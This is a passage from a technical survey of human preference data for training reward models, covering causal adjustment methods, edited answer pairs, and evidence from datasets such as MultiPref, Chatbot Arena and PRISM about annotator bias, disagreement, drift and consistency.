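The formula weights each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the votes on that prompt. In the medical example, it gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% for both kinds of question, the same result as random assignment would give.

This adjustment requires the developer to have measured every confounder. If age also influenced both questions and votes, adjusting for expertise alone could give the wrong result. The formula also requires overlap, a condition Le and colleagues don't state. If only experts asked specialized questions, the data would not contain laypeople's votes on them.

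Both datasets have this problem. In Anthropic's data, the confounder is the judge's goal, which always matches the type of prompt. In SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by user votes, the confounder is the community where the question appeared. A question posted in one community has no votes from other communities.

Causal DPO fills this gap by inserting random values of the confounder into the prompt while keeping the original vote. In the medical example, it would train the model on an expert's vote as if a layperson had cast it too. With unlimited data, the best fit for specialized questions would then be 75% under either label, which is the unadjusted figure. The training procedure therefore doesn't carry out the adjustment in the formula.

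Causal DPO still did better than DPO in most tests with three small language models. On SHP it predicted about 64% of new votes, compared with 59–61% for DPO. On Anthropic's data it predicted 58–63%, compared with 57–60% for DPO. These accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, so the test sets probably had only 256 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points. When an AI judge compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data, Causal DPO had a higher win rate than DPO in five of six cases. In the sixth, its win rate was 57.5%, compared with 58.2% for DPO and 59.9% for a variant called β-DPO.

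Predicting such votes better doesn't show that the adjustment worked, because new votes on specialized questions would again come mostly from experts. A model that predicted 75% would do better on those votes than one that correctly predicted 55% for the whole population.

Developers also don't always want the adjusted figure. If 90% of the people who ask specialized questions are experts, a developer who wants to satisfy the people asking should use 75%.

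### Changing one quality at a time

Adjustment corrects for who voted, but it can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of length if the two always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose collecting data by intervention, where a developer generates pairs of answers that differ in a single quality. The developer would choose qualities whose effect is still uncertain and balance the comparisons across groups of users. In the earlier example, comparing a long, accurate answer with a short, equally accurate one would determine $b$ for accurate answers, and the known sum would then give $a$. They also suggest asking people to explain their choices briefly.

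It is hard to change only one quality of a text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study this problem for reward models in *RATE*. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct estimate of the vowel's effect, zero, because neither has typos.

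Reber and colleagues prove that this double rewriting gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must add to the reward independently of the quality under study. Length may violate the first assumption, because lengthening an answer often adds information and shortening it doesn't. The measured effect of length would then include the value of that information.

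Developers can also show edited pairs to people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) collected human judgments on 100 pairs for each of several features, such as jargon, and measured how often preference models disagreed with the human majority. This comparison can reveal a bias that a model has and people don't, but it counts any bias that most people share as correct.

With perfect edits and enough votes, a developer learns how much a quality adds to the perceived reward of the people who judged. As with Ana and Ben, the developer can't tell from the votes how much of that is bias. Edited pairs don't remove confounding either, because if only experts judge the edited answers to specialized questions, the result measures only the experts' perceived reward.

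A developer can assign the labels for these pairs instead of relying on people's votes. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask a language model which qualities should count for a given question. A language model then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of those qualities, and they label the better version the winner. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, so that the reward model learns to ignore differences such as length when neither answer is relevant. Training on these pairs as well as ordinary votes raised average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by up to 5.4%.

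The assigned labels can separate accuracy from length even if the two always occur together in the original data. But the labels reflect the language model's judgment of what makes an answer good. If the language model lists thoroughness as a quality and makes answers more thorough by padding them, the reward model will learn to score padded answers higher, even if no human judge prefers them.

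## Which assumptions real feedback data break

Developers can meet some of the assumptions in the preceding sections by changing how they collect data, because they choose how many people judge each pair and who writes the prompts. Other assumptions depend on annotator behavior that developers don't control, such as whether length impresses annotators or whether someone would make the same choice again a week later. Developers have to check those assumptions against what annotators do. In this section, as in most of the nine cases, the intended preference is the developer's ordering of answers by quality.

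### What four datasets record

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the votes that Arena had collected by January 2024. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduce Community Alignment and compare it with PRISM. Here are these three datasets beside MultiPref, the source of the real votes in the BA-DPO experiments:

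| | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 41,844 | 243,329 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 227 | 90,051 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judgments per person | 184 (mean) | 2.7 (mean) | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |
| People judging the same answers | 4 | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Who writes the prompts | Someone else | The judge | The judge | Both |
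| Form of a judgment | Five-point preference | Vote, tie or "both are bad" | Score for each answer | Best of four |

Dawid–Skene requires several people to judge the same pair, and BA-DPO's theorem requires shared pairs to link the annotators. MultiPref meets both conditions, and part of Community Alignment can too. In PRISM and the Arena data, people judge only their own conversations, so neither result applies.

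Other datasets lose this information after collecting it. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), three to five people annotated each pair in HelpSteer2, and they had diverging preferences on 24% of the pairs. But the public version contains only combined scores, without the annotators' identities. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of annotators in HelpSteer2 and PRISM but couldn't in either.

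The number of votes per person matters most for the theorem about annotators whose biases differ, because it requires knowing which qualities each person ignores. Detecting a weight of 0.1 on length took about 3,000 votes. By the same calculation, 184 votes are enough to detect a weight of about 0.4, 67 votes a weight of about 0.7, and 19 votes a weight of about 1.5, but only if every comparison isolates the quality in question. So none of these datasets has enough votes from a typical annotator to distinguish a slight preference for length from no preference.

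Arena has grown since January 2024, mostly by adding voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a log ending in August 2024, with 1.8 million votes from 492,000 voter identifiers, an average of 3.7 each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one person may have several and an office may share one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the total had passed 3 million votes by April 2025.

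Deliberate repeats are rare. Cai and Li point out that a chatbot provider can't require them from its users, who ask whatever they like. Developers can require them from hired annotators, so datasets like MultiPref lack repeats by choice.

Some datasets contain other useful signals. Each judgment in Community Alignment is a choice among four answers. Choices among three or more answers can identify the tastes of a varied population when pairwise votes can't, but a developer who splits each choice into pairs may lose this advantage. Kaufmann and colleagues note that MultiPref records how long each annotation took. A developer could therefore try the response-time method on it, although the recorded time presumably includes reading both answers.

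Annotators called 26% of MultiPref's comparisons ties. In the later Arena log, voters chose a tie 19% of the time and judged both answers bad another 17% of the time. Ferrara et al. and Kaufmann et al. dropped MultiPref's ties before training, which also removed the evidence about who had no preference.

Jha reports that MultiPref's labels favour the answer in position B over the one in position A by 1.78 to 1. Annotators may have tended to choose B, or the better answers may have appeared there more often, which would violate the balance that the formula for three annotators assumes.

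### Which prompts and answers people see

When people write their own prompts, their tastes may correlate with what they ask about, as in the example of medical experts who like technical answers. Arena and PRISM have this problem, and so do the later turns of every conversation in Community Alignment. Chiang and colleagues expect Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who want to try the latest models. MultiPref's annotators judged answers to assigned prompts, but its experts had degrees in the relevant field, so a chemist's taste in answers counts mainly on chemistry questions.

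A dataset can also lack the answers that would reveal a preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among prepared answers to 20 everyday requests. Some answers expressed traditional values and others secular ones. Some stressed economic and physical security, and others self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. On average, a set of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time, and one that stressed security 30% of the time.

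One experiment tested whether a lack of variation among candidate answers affects training. GPT-4o labelled answers to PRISM's prompts by how well they expressed one chosen value, so the labels had a clear target and involved no human annotators. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, hardly moved towards that value. GPT-4o preferred their answers to those of the untrained models only about half of the time. The rate rose to roughly 70–90% when a single model wrote all the candidate answers together, with an instruction to make them represent diverse values. The labelling method was the same, so the original answers must have lacked the variation that training needed.

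There is strong evidence that ordinary feedback data violate the overlap assumption, which requires every relevant combination of qualities to occur. Developers can fix much of the problem by including an instruction to write diverse answers. This raised the share of answer sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and Community Alignment used the same approach.

### How people differ

The theorem about hidden groups assumes exactly two groups. In the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, people's scores on the two value dimensions formed a single peak near the balanced position, not two clusters. Each score averages only a handful of choices, so noise might have blurred two groups into one peak. Still, the survey offers little evidence for two groups.

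A hump near the middle of the scores is weak evidence for the sign estimator's assumption that utilities are symmetric around their average. But the scores are only counts of choices, so they wouldn't show whether a minority has far more at stake than everyone else, like the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison, so the annotators form two visible groups. Its creators assumed that annotators within each group don't vary, but Jha found that the two experts on a comparison gave different labels half the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, Jha found that the groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because comparisons where each group agrees internally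 are probably easier than average.

These results also make it harder to rely on experts for trusted labels. Experts who often disagree can still be right on average, but a developer needs many of their labels to estimate that average. The developer also can't tell from the disagreement whether experts share the crowd's preference for longer responses.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 annotators. Most had high reliability, but the method gave less weight to the votes of a sizeable minority. This is consistent with most annotators being careful and some careless, but such a method can also assign low reliability to a person with unusual tastes.

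The developer needs an outside standard to check whether voters are right on balance. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students serve as experts and rejudge 160 Arena comparisons, using search engines to check facts. Arena's users agreed with individual experts on 73–83% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 79–90%. All of these comparisons set GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model, so they were probably easier than comparisons between today's best models.

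### Leanings that annotators share

Ferrara and colleagues report that MultiPref's annotators favoured answers with Markdown as well as longer ones. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). The tilt that Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models is consistent with this.

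The evidence on confidence is weaker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer, but it doesn't measure this. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Against one weaker model, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the users' votes but 87% and 89% of the two experts'. Carelessness alone could explain this, because users who voted like the experts on most comparisons and voted at random on about a fifth would produce nearly the same result. A preference for confident answers could also explain it, and these figures don't distinguish the two.

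None of these figures shows how much of a leaning is bias. Ng and colleagues' result about shared factors also requires some annotators to be free of each leaning. The figures are averages, so they don't show whether any are.

### Errors that many judges make together

Chatbot users often complain that a model has got worse, and Chen and colleagues asked whether the users had changed instead. They analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters who stayed for at least a month became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher than earlier ones from their first recorded vote. The trend remained when the researchers controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts, although the log doesn't contain the prompts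 themselves.

People's choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend, with a margin of error of about 2 points over the whole period. During the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

Drift in annotators' thresholds favors methods that use only comparisons over methods that fix the scale of the reward with absolute ratings, which need stable thresholds. If annotators rate some answers in 2023 and others in 2024, the later answers will seem worse than they are. Developers can correct for this because the drift was common to nearly all models. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. To measure the drift in their own ratings, developers would need to keep some old answers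 and have people rate them again in every period.

Votes in the same study were far from independent. Allowing for events that affected all votes in a given week raised the uncertainty of the main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18 points. The estimate was therefore only about as precise as one from a seventh as many independent votes. These figures concern "both are bad" votes, and errors in choosing between answers may be less strongly correlated.

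AI judges share leanings too. Jha had three open-weight models judge comparisons from MultiPref, showing each pair of responses in both orders. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict both times, all three judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. Two of the judges came from one company and the third from another, so the pattern isn't limited to one developer. Across all comparisons, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of them were hard to distinguish from zero. Jha suggests that these models may have learned the crowd's tastes from crowdworkers' votes during training, but has no data to test this.

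Other influences on the AI judges were larger. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed their choice in 24–45% of comparisons. For one judge, changing only the output format left 47% of 500 verdicts unchanged. It moved 146 verdicts from A to B and 3 from B to A. Thousands of verdicts collected in one format therefore share the same error, which a majority vote won't remove. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for the judges' preference for a position, but there is no equally simple remedy for tastes they share.

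### Asking the same person again

In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer after three days in 68% of comparisons. That sounds low, but Bradley–Terry also predicts that people will waver. Someone who picks A with probability $p$ makes the same choice twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 68% when $p$ is 0.8. The result is therefore compatible with stable preferences of ordinary strength. In the comparisons where people had not called their first preference slight, they made the same choice in 34 of 46 cases, or 74%, as one would expect if stronger preferences waver less. The retest was small, so these rates are rough.

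People can be more consistent when the question is narrower. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two answers were, then rate the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of similarity. These were similarity ratings, so the result doesn't show that preferences are equally stable.

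The wording of the instructions also affects how much annotators agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* presents the most pessimistic evidence. In PRISM, one participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper examines 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. It classifies 57% of them as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference. But the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the sample can't show how common such inconsistency is.

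The paper's main count for PRISM is 136 large differences among 683 near-identical cases (20%). It also reports that the median annotator's scores differed in more than half of similar cases, but this figure probably overstates the problem. The appendix reports a rate between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, while real inconsistency should become rarer as the cases become more alike. PRISM's participants score several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of these pairs may consist of two different answers, in which case the different scores would simply reflect the participant's preferences.

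The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, on a scale up to 100, how harmful it would be to answer each prompt. They did not compare answers. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and each theme with at least five ratings, the researchers calculated

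$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the person's ratings}}.$$

They then split the annotators at the median for consistency. To imitate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce the 18.6% figure, which would fit 17 out of about 91 prompts or 28 out of about 150.

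A larger problem is that this measure can penalize careful judgment. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about self-harm at 80, while another gives 95 to a request for methods and 5 to a request for ways to help a friend. The second annotator's ratings vary much more within the theme, so the filter is more likely to remove that annotator, who noticed the difference between the requests. The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. The paper interprets this as a bias among unstable annotators, but some of the consistent annotators may just have treated whole topics as harmful. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators can change safety labels, but it doesn't show that the remaining annotators were more accurate. The paper leaves open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

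A smaller test in the same paper is better evidence of instability. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by at most 15 points in 71%. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how common such differences are.

### Changes in a rater's state

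Annotators may also judge differently when they are tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a framework for auditing such changes. It contains definitions, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data of its own. They write a person's reward as $r(x,y \mid s)$, where $s$ is the person's state. The votes then reveal an average over states:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1 \mid s) - r(x,y_2 \mid s)\big)\big].$$

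Suppose rested annotators give a frank answer a reward 0.5 higher than a soothing one, but strain adds 2 to the soothing answer's reward. The frank answer then wins 62% of votes from rested annotators and 18% from strained ones. If half of the votes come from strained annotators, it wins only 40% overall. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not change this, even if each annotator's state varied independently. If a whole team works under the same pressure, their errors are also correlated.

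Most public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, and much less comes from people who compare answers. It is plausible that strain affects comparisons too, since the same companies may assign both kinds of work. Testing this requires records of who made each judgment, what they had seen before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks. Public datasets usually lack most of these records. A developer could collect them, or randomly assign some comparisons to the start of a shift and others to the end.

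The drift in Arena's votes shows that people's standards can change together over months, but it doesn't confirm this hypothesis. Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to people getting used to better models. The drift was also in the absolute part of the judgment, while strain would cause the problem above only if it changed which answer people prefer.

### When a violation matters little

Random errors often leave the ranking intact. If annotators accidentally reverse 10% of their choices, regardless of the pair, a win rate of 73% falls to 68%, but the better answer still wins most comparisons.

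Even systematic differences between annotators can cancel when the goal is to rank models. Jha got the same ranking of MultiPref's six models from the experts' labels as from the crowd's, although the two groups disagreed about many individual comparisons. The same happened with six models in another dataset, MT-Bench. The errors favoured one model on some prompts and its rival on others, so each model's overall win rate changed by at most 2 or 3 percentage points.

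This result partly depends on having only a few models, with large gaps between them. When Jha resampled the comparisons, switching groups changed the ranking in 28% of cases. The estimated probability that at least one model would change place was 86% with ten models spread evenly over the same range, and nearly 100% with twenty. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care if two closely ranked models swap places.

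A reward model learns from individual labels, so developers have less reason to expect errors to cancel in training. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a model on human preferences, then flipped the labels that contradicted the model's predictions, which were 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Language models trained on the resulting labels improved more than those trained on the originals. This suggests that wrong labels do harm in practice, but the result would be the same if whoever judged the language models favored the same kinds of responses as the model used to flip the labels.

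The clearest evidence that training picks up a bias comes from experiments in which researchers planted one, such as the names in the BA-DPO experiments or the phrases in the CARD and CausalRM experiments. These show what would happen if real data contained a bias or misleading association of the same form and strength. The evidence from real annotators mostly concerns models from 2023 and 2024. Annotators who compare today's answers may have different biases, since most of those answers may already be long, confident and well formatted. If two answers barely differ in length, a preference for length can hardly affect the vote, but we also can't learn from the vote how much length is worth.

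### The assumptions graded

In the table below, "contradicted" means that real feedback data violate the assumption. "Doubtful" means that there are good reasons against it but no decisive evidence, and "untested" means that the evidence above doesn't settle whether it holds. "Satisfiable by design" means that developers can make the assumption true, or check it, through how they collect data. The rows follow the order of the nine cases.

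| Assumption | Evidence | Grade | Conclusion it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge picks the better answer more often than not | Arena users mostly agreed with experts who checked facts | Satisfiable by design, using pairs with known answers | The sign of the reward |
| Annotators' errors are independent | People share a taste for length, and AI judges share a lean towards the crowd | Contradicted | Accuracies estimated with Dawid–Skene |
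| Identified annotators judge the same pairs | True of MultiPref, but not of PRISM or Arena | Satisfiable by design | Differences between annotators' biases in BA-DPO |
| Each annotator's bias is the same on every prompt | No direct measurement | Untested | How much length is worth on different prompts |
| There are exactly two groups of annotators | Survey scores form one hump, and MultiPref's experts often disagree with each other | Doubtful | Group preferences recovered from anonymous votes |
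| People's utilities are symmetric around the average | Survey choices centre near balance, but their strength is unknown | Untested | The sign estimator's ranking by average utility |
| Repeated votes are independent given a person's preferences | Deliberate repeats are rare, and people may remember their first choice | Untested | Lasting disagreement and average utility estimated from repeats |
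| Everyone is equally cautious | MultiPref records annotation times, but they don't isolate the decision | Untested | Average utility estimated from response times |
| The thresholds for absolute ratings stay fixed | "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 points a month for unchanged models | Contradicted over time, but old answers can serve as a reference | The scale and zero point of the reward |
| Trusted annotators lack the shared bias | Experts and crowdworkers differ, but nobody knows their true biases | Untested | The overall level of bias |
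| Quality is independent of the proxy | Some requests need longer answers | Doubtful | The claim that CARD's bias-free factors contain all of quality |
| No bias is common to all annotators | Many people favour length, and most cast too few votes to reveal exceptions | Doubtful | The claim that shared factors are the intended ones |
| What people judge is unrelated to their tastes | Users of Arena and PRISM write their own prompts | Satisfiable by design | Predictions for people who ask other questions |
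| Every relevant combination of qualities occurs | Sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time | Contradicted, but developers can generate more varied answers | Predictions for rare kinds of answer |
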